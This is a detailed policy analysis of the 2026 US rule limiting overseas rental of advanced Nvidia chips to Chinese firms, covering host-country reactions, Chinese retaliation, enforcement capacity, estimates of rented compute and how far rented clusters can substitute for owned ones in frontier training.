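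Losing the customer costs a provider like Datasection far more than checking it. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a former manager of a Malaysian data center project as saying that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said operators may have ordered large amounts of electricity in advance and reserved half of the capacity for Chinese clients. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cites bankers who said about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled. But they said so three days before BIS announced its rule, when the smuggling investigations and the expectation of new controls had already frightened lenders.

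Data centers with other customers are less exposed, and many in Malaysia also run social media and online shopping services. A Johor property consultant told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left.

Early prices suggest a moderate loss. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that rents for Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip, fell about 7 percent in a month. At rents 7 percent lower, Datasection's contract for 5,000 chips would bring in about 1.4 times their purchase price instead of 1.5, before electricity and other costs. An operator that finds a new tenant can absorb the lower rent, but one that built for a single Chinese customer and can't replace it may be unable to repay its loans.

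*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data center company Digital Realty, as saying "it's still an interim rule". BIS can change it.

### Whether operators would turn to Chinese chips

Opponents also argue that controls will hurt the United States. They say that screening makes American chips more expensive to operate, and that banning some customers makes the chips less profitable. Foreign data centers then buy Chinese chips, which come without Washington's conditions. Tan adds that Southeast Asian countries might then reject American technical standards and data rules. The region's market for leased data center space is expected to grow 42 percent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years, so losing a customer there could matter for a long time.

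In 2026, however, China has few chips to sell them. Tan describes a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export. The estimate that the Institute for Security and Technology cites implies that Chinese factories would make fewer than half a million chips comparable to the H200 that year. Including its share of the server's power, an H200 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, so half a million would need roughly 650 megawatts. Mustaffa puts the maximum demand of Malaysia's 117 data centers, some still under construction, at 23,500 megawatts. If China exported all of those chips to Malaysia, they would use about 3 percent of that power. The comparison is rough, because operators may never build some of the capacity and will fill much of the rest with ordinary servers. Chinese chips also tend to need more electricity for the same work, but no plausible correction for these factors would make China a large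 supplier this year.

Chinese companies are short of computing power at home, too. If a company loses access to the Blackwells it rents in Johor and manages to get Huawei chips, it has little reason to send them there unless it needs them close to foreign users.

Operators' actions since the rule support the same conclusion. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have gone up for sale, many of them first meant for data centers with Chinese customers, and that Asian data centers are courting American buyers as new tenants for Nvidia chips. Nvidia also doesn't necessarily sell fewer chips overall. CNAS found in May that production was the bottleneck, and when that is the case, Nvidia can sell the chips to someone else.

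The argument is stronger over a longer period. Operators replace their chips every three or four years, so one that buys from Nvidia in 2026 will choose again around 2030. If Chinese factories are making many more chips by then and American licenses are still slow, some operators could well switch to Chinese chips.

### Host governments

In May 2026 Tan predicted that host countries would object to controls on cloud services because the controls would cost them revenue and extend American authority over infrastructure on their soil. The Southeast Asian governments' public statements since November have been much milder than Tan predicted.

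Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Yet its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply and said the rules would give investors "clear direction". Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he asked Washington how licensing would work and what the rule meant for data centers that serve third parties. He was firmer about the suspicion that chips had left Malaysia illegally, and wanted to know which companies had sent them and to see the shipping documents, because "we cannot simply accuse".

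Four days before BIS announced its rule, Johari said Malaysia was considering its own law to monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law could partly answer the sovereignty objection, because Malaysian officials would do the inspecting.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country does not enforce other countries' export controls. But he promised action against companies that use Singapore to get around them, and offered to help American officials carry out checks there. Wong thought the effect on trade manageable because Nvidia booked 22 percent of its chip revenue through Singapore, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). He was more concerned about that 1 percent. On 17 November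 a Singaporean minister and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, agreed to work on "trusted access" for users in Singapore, so Singapore seems to be bargaining for easier licenses rather than opposing the rule.

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared for the rule and did not want to be a hub for sending American chips on to China. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect them, as Ang reports.

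These governments' statements show that they will cooperate with the rule, but they may dislike it more than they admit. They have reasons not to criticize it openly, since their data centers need Nvidia's chips, which now require BIS's permission, and the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026.

Brazil has a better grievance. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) points out that BIS never explains why it put Brazil on a list with four Southeast Asian countries. The Brazilian Report suspects the reason is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data center. According to Pérez's *Brasil es la primera víctima inesperada del escándalo de Nvidia* (2026), shipments need a license even if the chips stay in Brazil, and companies headquartered in the United States can get better terms by supplying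 certain information. American cloud companies may therefore find it easier than Brazilian ones to install chips in São Paulo. That is awkward for President Lula's government, which, as Brookings puts it, has staked its reputation on AI sovereignty.

*EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the rule could also affect private data centers built under a Brazilian tax scheme and the Brazilian federal government's planned purchase of a supercomputer. Queiroz stresses that the rule is a license requirement, not an embargo, so BIS can approve such purchases. Still, a Brazilian government supercomputer has nothing to do with Chinese companies renting chips. The Brazilian government first responded by assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). A week later,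 *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump* (Galão, 2026) listed the chip dispute among the reasons relations between the US and Brazilian governments had soured again.

### Beijing's objection and the threat of retaliation

China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November that the United States had "abused export controls" and interfered in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It also promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, carries the statement.

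The complaint has some force for a deal like Tencent's in Osaka, where a Japanese company serves a Chinese one and no American company is party to the contract. The US government answers that the chips remain under US export law wherever they are. China has claimed similar powers. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made products would need a Chinese license if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value.

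Beijing's rare earth restrictions are the main reason to take the threat seriously. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. It announced much wider controls in October, less than two weeks after the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies. A one-year truce that began on 10 November 2025 suspended the October controls and the US subsidiary rule but left the April licenses in force. Tan considers the truce a tactical pause rather than a change in policy.

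China can do real damage this way. According to Tan, it makes 93 percent of the world's magnets of this kind. It also refines about 91 percent of the world's rare earths, according to an International Energy Agency figure cited in The Star's *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race* (2026). The pressure seems to have worked in 2025, since Washington suspended an export control about six weeks after issuing it.

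That precedent doesn't settle what Beijing will do about rentals. In 2025 Beijing was also responding to tariffs, and the rule on subsidiaries affected far more Chinese companies than a control on large AI clusters abroad. BIS issued the November rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping, during what Tang calls a fragile truce between the two countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, also notes that the threat came close to the summit. On 26 November, Stan still described the countermeasures as a threat.

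Supporters of controls can reply that Beijing will in effect choose American export policy if Washington gives up a measure whenever Beijing threatens to retaliate. But the United States would still need another source of rare earths, and Brazil has the largest reserves after China. Lula told Trump in May 2026 that any investor willing to refine the minerals in Brazil was welcome, according to The Star. Putting Brazil on the list of risky destinations is unlikely to help American companies that want to accept.

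### Whether BIS has enough staff

A rule on rentals gives BIS much more to check. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that found the hardware controls alone already strain BIS's resources. Rentals are harder to follow than shipments because a data center can change its customers without moving any chips.

Investigating even one company can take a long time. Tham reports that BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, and BIS added the company to the Entity List 17 months later. BIS would also have many data centers to check. The new rule's limit of about 760 H100s equals roughly one megawatt of servers, while Malaysia's data centers have an average maximum demand of about 200 megawatts. Almost any of them could exceed the limit by giving a small part of its space to AI chips for Chinese customers.

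BIS may not have drafted the rule it now has to enforce. Stan reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The best reply is that BIS can leave much of the policing to companies that fear losing their supply of chips. Some sellers of Nvidia chips now refuse to supply neoclouds that will rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies, according to two people cited in CNBC's report, which Stan summarizes. That is stricter than both the rule and Nvidia's own limit of half a partner's capacity. Opponents can now also complain that sellers are turning away business that the rule allows.

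With more staff, BIS could investigate more providers and decide faster on applications from legitimate ones. Tan also proposes that BIS scrutinize only applications for clusters large enough to train frontier models. That would save work, but a Chinese company could then split a training run among several smaller clusters.

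## How much computing power is rented

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that Chinese companies rent, though all three positions depend on the amount. If the amount is small, a control on rentals would withhold little computing power from Chinese developers, and American companies would lose little business. The main estimates for 2026 are 670,000 and about one million H100-equivalents. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

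### Why nobody has a count

Cloud providers know how many chips each customer uses, but their contracts are private. For the article *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, but none would say. King knows of no provider that shares the figure with the US government either.

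Even the providers' own records could give an inaccurate total. When a Chinese university buys through a reseller, the provider may know only the reseller's identity. A Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese under the headquarters test but as a local customer if classified by billing address. It is also debatable whether a total for "China" should include chips that ByteDance rents in Malaysia to serve TikTok users in Europe.

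Sometimes it is unclear whether a chip is rented. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Alibaba's loans to Megaspeed make it look almost as if Alibaba owned the chips. Nvidia's audit in late 2025 found about 86,000 of the at least 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000, equal to about 111,000 H100s, among alleged cases of smuggling. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. If so, most of the 50,000 should be removed from the smuggling figures, and some may belong in the rental figures.

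Satellite images show a data center's buildings and cooling equipment but not its tenants. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that one campus in Johor holds 584,000 H100-equivalents, and lists the owner of the chips as unknown. That is almost as much computing power as King estimates Chinese companies rent in total, so a wrong guess about the campus's tenants could make an estimate of the total badly wrong.

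### King's range and the figure IAPS cites

King gives a range from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper end, King starts with Epoch AI's count of roughly 20 million sold worldwide between 2022 and the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting what American frontier labs use leaves about 11 million. King then sorts through the chips that Epoch AI groups under "Other" buyers and arrives at 9 million that are available to rent. Companies all over the world compete for those chips, so the figure only sets an upper limit on Chinese rentals.

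The lower end, 670,000, comes from news reports, press releases and earnings calls about what Chinese companies rent. King calls it a lower bound but thinks the true amount is probably close to it, if the reports are accurate. Unreported deals would make the true amount higher, but it could also be below 670,000 if some announced clusters were never finished.

IAPS writes that the minimum amount of rented computing power Chinese companies reportedly use could raise China's computing power by at least 60 percent in 2026. Its endnote cites King for the 670,000 figure, so the two publications share a single estimate.

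King also expects the AI chips China owns in 2026 to amount to less than 5 percent of what the United States owns. Increasing that amount by 60 percent would bring China to less than 8 percent. Supporters of open access can fairly point out that this is still small, though a Chinese developer competes with individual American companies, not with the whole country.

### ChinaTalk's two totals

ChinaTalk estimated China's total computing power in two ways and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents each time. The authors worked separately and compared results only after finishing.

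The ChinaTalk article on supply estimates Chinese companies' remote access at 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million, and calls this part of the supply "the mother of all uncertainties". By comparison, it estimates that Chinese companies legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign makers, smugglers brought in 452,000, and Chinese chipmakers produced 904,000.

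The remote-access figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain number at random from a plausible range, thousands of times, and shows how the totals vary. The author set ranges for known projects by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, and for rentals in American, European and other Asian data centers. The largest uncertainty was an Oracle cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses. The author then raised the total by a multiplier to allow for undiscovered rentals. No direct evidence supports the size of that multiplier, and a different choice would change the result a great deal.

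King considers the one million figure similar to the 670,000 figure, but their agreement is only weak confirmation because both analysts relied on public reports of the same deals.

A second ChinaTalk article of the same title bases its estimate on demand for computing power. It estimates that chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses of finished models need 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so this work requires 431,000. Training needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. The article then assumes that only 20 percent of the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because the others are in transit, waiting for installation or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 20 percent gives a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents bought. The total would be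 1.9 million at 30 percent and 5.6 million at 10 percent.

This calculation seems to count idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes serving chips that are waiting for requests and training chips that stand idle for eight months of the year. If 20 percent is the share of chips working at a given moment, it should apply only to the working chips, which number 237,000 for serving users and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million, half the published total.

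The two totals also measure different things. The supply figure includes a million rented H100-equivalents. The demand figure starts from everything Chinese companies run, perhaps partly on rented chips, but scales it up using a percentage meant for chips China has bought. If the demand figure of 2.8 million counts only purchased chips, the comparable supply figure is 1.8 million, and the two articles' totals no longer match.

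The 2.8 million figure has since appeared with yet another meaning in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report from October that remote access alone would give China that many H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, up from about one million in 2026. That forecast came before the November rule.

### Why the same rentals can be 60 percent or 24 percent

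King's 670,000 is about 60 percent of 1.1 million, the number of chips China already has, so rental adds about 60 percent to that stock. It is also about 24 percent of 2.8 million, a total that already includes rented chips.

King's "over 60 percent" implies a total of at most 1.1 million chips. That total probably leaves out smuggled chips, because Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk counts 1.36 million legally imported and Chinese-made chips, or 1.82 million including smuggled ones. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000, is higher than ChinaTalk's, but adding it to Epoch AI's 1.2 million gives almost the same total.

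| What the base counts | Size of base | Added by renting 670,000 | Added by renting 1,026,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's implied base | 1.1 million | 61% | 93% |
| ChinaTalk: legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.36 million | 49% | 75% |
| ChinaTalk: the same, plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 37% | 56% |
| Epoch AI: legal, Chinese-made and smuggled chips | 1.86 million | 36% | 55% |

The rows that include smuggled chips are the better guide to how much rental adds to Chinese companies' computing power, because a smuggled H100 trains models as well as a legal one. On that basis, rental adds between a third and a little over half under the two main estimates. Across ChinaTalk's full range for rentals, it would add 33 to 99 percent.

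ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million includes its own estimate of rentals, which is larger than King's 670,000, so dividing King's figure by that total would be a mistake. Replacing ChinaTalk's rental estimate with King's lowers China's total to about 2.5 million and gives a rented share of 27 percent.

The base could be far too low. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, according to data from their research firm, SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI's figures for the mix of Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2025 imply roughly 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If that many were smuggled in, 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would add only about 26 percent to the base. However, some of the smuggled chips may have arrived in 2026, after the period that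 Epoch AI and ChinaTalk cover.

A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's supply article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. This allows a rough check of ChinaTalk's figure of 1.82 million H100-equivalents. The government's figure equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if officials counted 16-bit operations, but only half as many if they counted 8-bit operations.

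Comparing figures from different dates tends to exaggerate how much computing power rental adds. The base figures mostly cover chips that China had by the end of 2025, but some of the largest rental projects were still plans in 2026. A fair comparison would add the chips that Chinese companies bought and made in 2026 to the base.

The H100-equivalent is also an imperfect unit. ChinaTalk counts almost 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. This understates the base's capacity to serve users. ChinaTalk counts Huawei's chips at their advertised speed, which they may not reach in practice, so it may overstate the base's capacity for any purpose.

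### What the known deals add up to

The documented deals, even including planned ones, account for less than half of King's figure of 670,000. In the table below, each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s.

| State of the deal | Renter and chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Reportedly in use or available | Tencent in Japan and Australia, INF Tech in Jakarta, ByteDance's existing servers at Aolani, the four engineers' cluster in Malaysia | About 49,000 |
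| Recorded by Megaspeed, completion unknown | Alibaba's subsidiary Apex | 63,000 to 129,000 |
| Planned or under consideration | ByteDance in Malaysia and Indonesia | About 108,000 |
| Total | | 220,000 to 285,000 |

Tencent's chips make up more than three-quarters of the first row, which also includes about 3,300 chips for Aolani, roughly the number that $100 million would buy at the price Megaspeed paid. Tom's Hardware reports that Aolani had leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. ByteDance's row includes a possible cluster of 7,000 B200s in Indonesia and the 36,000 planned for Malaysia.

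The range for Apex depends on how the entries overlap. The low figure counts the 2,248 H200 servers and 249 Blackwell racks that Megaspeed appears to have ordered for Apex. The high figure is based on the assumption that the 615 systems in the largest deposit are full racks of 72 chips and include those 249 racks.

The known deals equal about 33 to 43 percent of King's estimate and 21 to 28 percent of ChinaTalk's. Only the chips in the first row, about 7 percent of King's estimate, have been reported as running for a Chinese customer or ready for one. Much of the gap between the known deals and the estimates probably lies in clusters that are publicly known but whose size analysts have to infer, above all Oracle's in Johor.

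Two other figures from SemiAnalysis suggest that the table of deals is far from complete. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) forecasts that large Chinese cloud companies will double their leased overseas data center capacity between 2026 and 2029, to about 4 gigawatts. That implies about 2 gigawatts in 2026, enough for 1.9 million H100-equivalents if AI chips took up all of it. The actual number is lower because these companies also run ordinary cloud services abroad and lease space before they can fill it. But the 2 gigawatts exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds, which number in the hundreds of thousands according to the paper.

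The firm has also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If all of this were three years of rental income at the price Tencent reportedly pays, it would cover about 390,000 H100-equivalents. The sum may include construction or hardware, and a canceled plan is not an existing rental. Still, the sum is larger than all the deals in the table.

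### The BIS review and the data that would settle it

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a senior White House official accused the company of obtaining banned Nvidia chips illegally and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department. A few days later, BIS's enforcement arm started its review of overseas rentals. Bloomberg made the review public on 7 August.

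According to Stanciuc, the investigators were drawing up two lists of countries. One covered countries with black markets that move restricted chips into China, which is ordinary work for an enforcement office. The other covered countries hosting restricted chips that Chinese companies use remotely, which was unusual because those companies were generally breaking no law. The lists can help officials decide where to look, but BIS would need records from the companies involved to measure how much computing power is rented.

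The most useful record would be each provider's chip-hours, grouped by chip model and by where the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. Chip-hours are better than a count of chips because a company that rents a cluster for one month gets a twelfth of the computing time it would get by renting it for a year. ChinaTalk's supply article argues that collecting this data would take an act of Congress or the customer-identification rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. Nvidia's sales records would not be enough because they show who bought the chips but not who uses them.

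However, Nvidia may have better information on rentals than its sales records provide. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company requires its cloud partners to keep 51 percent of their business non-Chinese. To enforce that quota, Nvidia would need to know roughly how much of each partner's capacity goes to Chinese customers. Those figures would cover much of Southeast Asia, but not providers outside Nvidia's partner program.

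Spending or electricity figures from the renters would also narrow the range considerably. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing power at 1.74 million H100-equivalents from the electrical capacity the company disclosed, and at 1.64 million from its reported cloud spending. These two estimates are far closer to each other than any for Chinese rentals.

By the same method, ByteDance's disputed budget of up to $7 billion for 2025 would rent about 640,000 H100-equivalents for a year at Tencent's reported price, nearly as many as King estimates for all Chinese companies together. But the money might have covered several years or other costs. ByteDance's bills for cloud services outside China would show whether it accounts for most of the rentals.

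## Whether rented chips can replace owned ones for frontier training

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that they rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and estimates that Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A developer therefore doesn't have to own chips to train a frontier model. The difficulty for a Chinese company is renting enough chips in one place and keeping access to them until the training run ends.

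### What each kind of work needs

Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of words of text, makes the heaviest demands on a cluster. The chips share the work on each batch of text and must combine their results before starting the next, so a slow connection delays them all. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on training methods, models this stage for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, assuming 2,048 H100s in 256 servers with a 400-gigabit-per-second link for each chip. The developer needs all the chips close together for weeks or months, but its engineers can be anywhere, because only the traffic between the chips has to be that fast.

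Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training. The model attempts problems, and the developer adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that succeed. Most of the chips generate these attempts, which they can do without constantly exchanging results. Each chip also gets less done than in pre-training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pre-training uses 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning at most 20 percent. A developer may therefore need many chips for this stage, but it can rent them in several places.

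Research experiments take up more of the budget than either stage of the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that the runs behind released models accounted for only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published their spending when they went public. The rest went mostly to testing ideas, producing training data and training unreleased models. Many of these jobs fit on a small part of a cluster, so a developer can spread them over whatever it manages to rent.

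Serving a model to users takes many chips around the clock, but each copy of the model needs only a few servers. Running the model in Malaysia for users in China adds only a fraction of a second to a chatbot's answers, which often take several seconds anyway.

### Training a model from another country

Huang and Lin report that the developer whose engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives in March 2025 had first rented from the same data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its sellers then began to check more strictly who was using the chips, and the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. Reserving the cluster thus involved some concealment, even though renting it was generally lawful.

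The engineers carried their 80 terabytes of data by plane, on 60 hard drives, because they expected an internet transfer to take months. The transfer would have taken two and a half months at an average of 100 megabits per second, 7.4 days at 1 gigabit per second, and about 18 hours at 10 gigabits. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* assumes that each drive held 80 terabytes, or 4.8 petabytes in all, which would take more than a year at 1 gigabit per second and 44 days at 10. But the total was almost certainly 80 terabytes, because no single hard drive on sale in 2025 could hold that much.

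A developer with a good connection can send the training text for a large language model to an overseas data center over the internet, without carrying it there on hard drives. Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, according to *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025). At about four bytes per token, that is about 62 terabytes.

Before the flight, the engineers spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because they knew major changes would be hard to make once the data was abroad. Smaller problems are easier to fix remotely. An engineer in Beijing can read the error messages, correct the program and restart the job, while the data center's staff replace broken parts. All cloud customers, including American ones, work this way.

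During a run, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else the chips need to resume training. For a model with a trillion weights, a checkpoint might be 12 terabytes, which takes less than three hours to send to China at 10 gigabits per second. If Washington cut off a developer that had copied its checkpoints there, the developer would lose the chips but keep nearly all of the training it had done, and could continue on other chips if it found them.

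The finished model is smaller. The engineers came back from Malaysia with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the model's parameters. At 1 gigabit per second, transferring 300 gigabytes would take 40 minutes.

### How long 2,300 or 15,000 Blackwells would take

Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token. K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters on each token, so its pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Its successor, Kimi K3, was released in July 2026. Genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says K3 uses 104.2 billion of its 2.78 trillion parameters. Pre-training K3 on the same amount of data as K2 would have taken about 10²⁵ operations, or about 2 × 10²⁵ with twice the data.

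The largest American training runs are much bigger. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It puts Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

The table below applies these figures to the clusters that INF Tech and Tencent reportedly rent. It assumes that each Blackwell chip can perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and achieves 30 percent of that in practice.

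| Training run | Operations | 2,300 Blackwells | 15,000 Blackwells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 20 days | 3 days |
| Kimi K3, if Moonshot used as much data as for K2 | 10²⁵ | 65 days | 10 days |
| A model just above Epoch AI's 10²⁶ mark | 10²⁶ | 1.8 years | 3.4 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 9 years | 17 months |

Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, equates 330 B200s with 750 H100s under the November rule, which would make the times about 10% longer. Training with 8-bit numbers could shorten them by about a third. As a rough check, 2,300 Blackwells could train DeepSeek's V3 model in about 20 days, based on the 2.788 million GPU-hours the company reported using on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese developers underreport their computing time and adds 50%, which would make it 30 days.

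Tan writes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model, but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. That is about right for a model of Grok 4's size, which would take some 86,000 Blackwells to train in three months. But INF Tech's cluster could pre-train a model like K2, one of the strongest open models of 2025, in three weeks.

Tencent's 15,000 chips would be enough to train a model like K3 several times over. Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by The Next Web. If those were H200s, as several sources said, they equal about 8,000 Blackwells in computing power. The 36,000 Blackwells that ByteDance reportedly planned to use in Malaysia could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in seven months. By then American developers would probably have moved on to larger runs, because the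 computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI.

These times cover only the final run. A developer that spends 10 to 20 percent of its research computing on final runs needs five to ten times as much computing in total, though not all in one cluster. ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese developers together use about 298 million H100-hours a year for training and experiments. Tencent's cluster could supply almost 90 percent of that if it ran four-fifths of the time. The estimate, which ChinaTalk scaled up from DeepSeek's V3 run, is probably too low for 2026, since one company's rental is unlikely to be so large a part of the country's training.

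### Splitting a run over several sites

Datasection's 15,000 chips are split between Osaka and Sydney, so Tencent may not be able to use them as one cluster. Tan warns that developers could spread a training run over several data centers to hide its size.

Training a frontier model on chips rented in different countries is hard because the connection between the sites is slow. On the cluster described in *Dion3*, one step of K2's training would take about 21 seconds at 30 percent of peak speed. If the cluster were split between two countries, the halves would have to exchange about two terabytes after every step. That would take 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so the chips would be idle almost all the time.

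Developers can get around this by letting each site work alone for many steps before the sites combine their results. If the sites combine results every 100 steps, the chips compute for 35 minutes between exchanges, and the 27-minute transfer can run in the background. *Streaming DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2025) reports results similar to ordinary training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth, but its models had at most a few billion parameters, hundreds of times fewer than K3. Reinforcement learning is easier to split across sites. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using it to train a model with 32 billion parameters on computers around the world.

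Splitting a run therefore makes smaller clusters more useful, but it doesn't yet make them a full substitute for a large one. To match K3's 20,000 chips with clusters below the November rule's limit, a developer would have to rent in about 27 data centers and keep them all working at the same pace. It could more easily keep its best cluster for the final run and use the others for experiments, which requires no new methods.

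### Where Chinese companies trained their models

Alibaba and ByteDance train models on leased clusters of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to TechSpot. A data center executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who want the best hardware and need to comply with export rules. Tan writes that the two companies "seem to have primarily relied" on such chips for their most advanced models, which would include Alibaba's Qwen. The evidence is mostly press reporting that doesn't specify which cluster was used for which model.

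DeepSeek is the best example of a developer that succeeded with chips located in China. It used H800s, which Nvidia can no longer sell there, so a new company could not lawfully copy its approach today.

Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement for 20,000 chips, and it declined to say which chips they were. It is also unclear whether the chips were in China, because Chinese cloud companies sometimes rent restricted chips abroad and then rent them out to customers at home.

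Moonshot apparently had Blackwells as well, and three people told The Information that it trained K3 partly on them. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who accused the company in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable, identified the chips as GB300s and said Moonshot used them "likely to train its AI models" (The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*). A person familiar with the company confirmed that it had access to Blackwells in Southeast Asia, but did not say whether Moonshot rented them or bought them in breach of US rules. Cornelißen cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for K3's development.

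Moonshot therefore trained K3 largely on chips it did not own, some of them probably outside China. Nobody has shown how much of the training happened abroad.

Two smaller developers also depended on rented chips. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax used only cloud services for its research computing, and that Z.ai relied mainly on outside providers. This is evidence that renting works, but not that they rented overseas, because both companies could have rented inside China. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Z.ai has since switched on part of its own data center, which uses Chinese chips.

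### Whether a shortage of chips holds them back

Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for K3 in July 2026, four days after announcing it, because it did not have enough computing power to meet demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). The company was short of chips for serving users, but that kind of shortage also leaves fewer chips for research. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, which draws on visits to several Chinese developers, also concludes that a lack of computing power was holding them back.

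Developers can partly make up for a chip shortage with better methods. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company "didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had concentrated on research and efficiency instead (Fortune, 2026). K3's technical report gives an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times over K2. But Moonshot also made K3 much larger than K2 and wants K4 to be larger still. The Information's sources say it needs more of Nvidia's advanced chips for K4.

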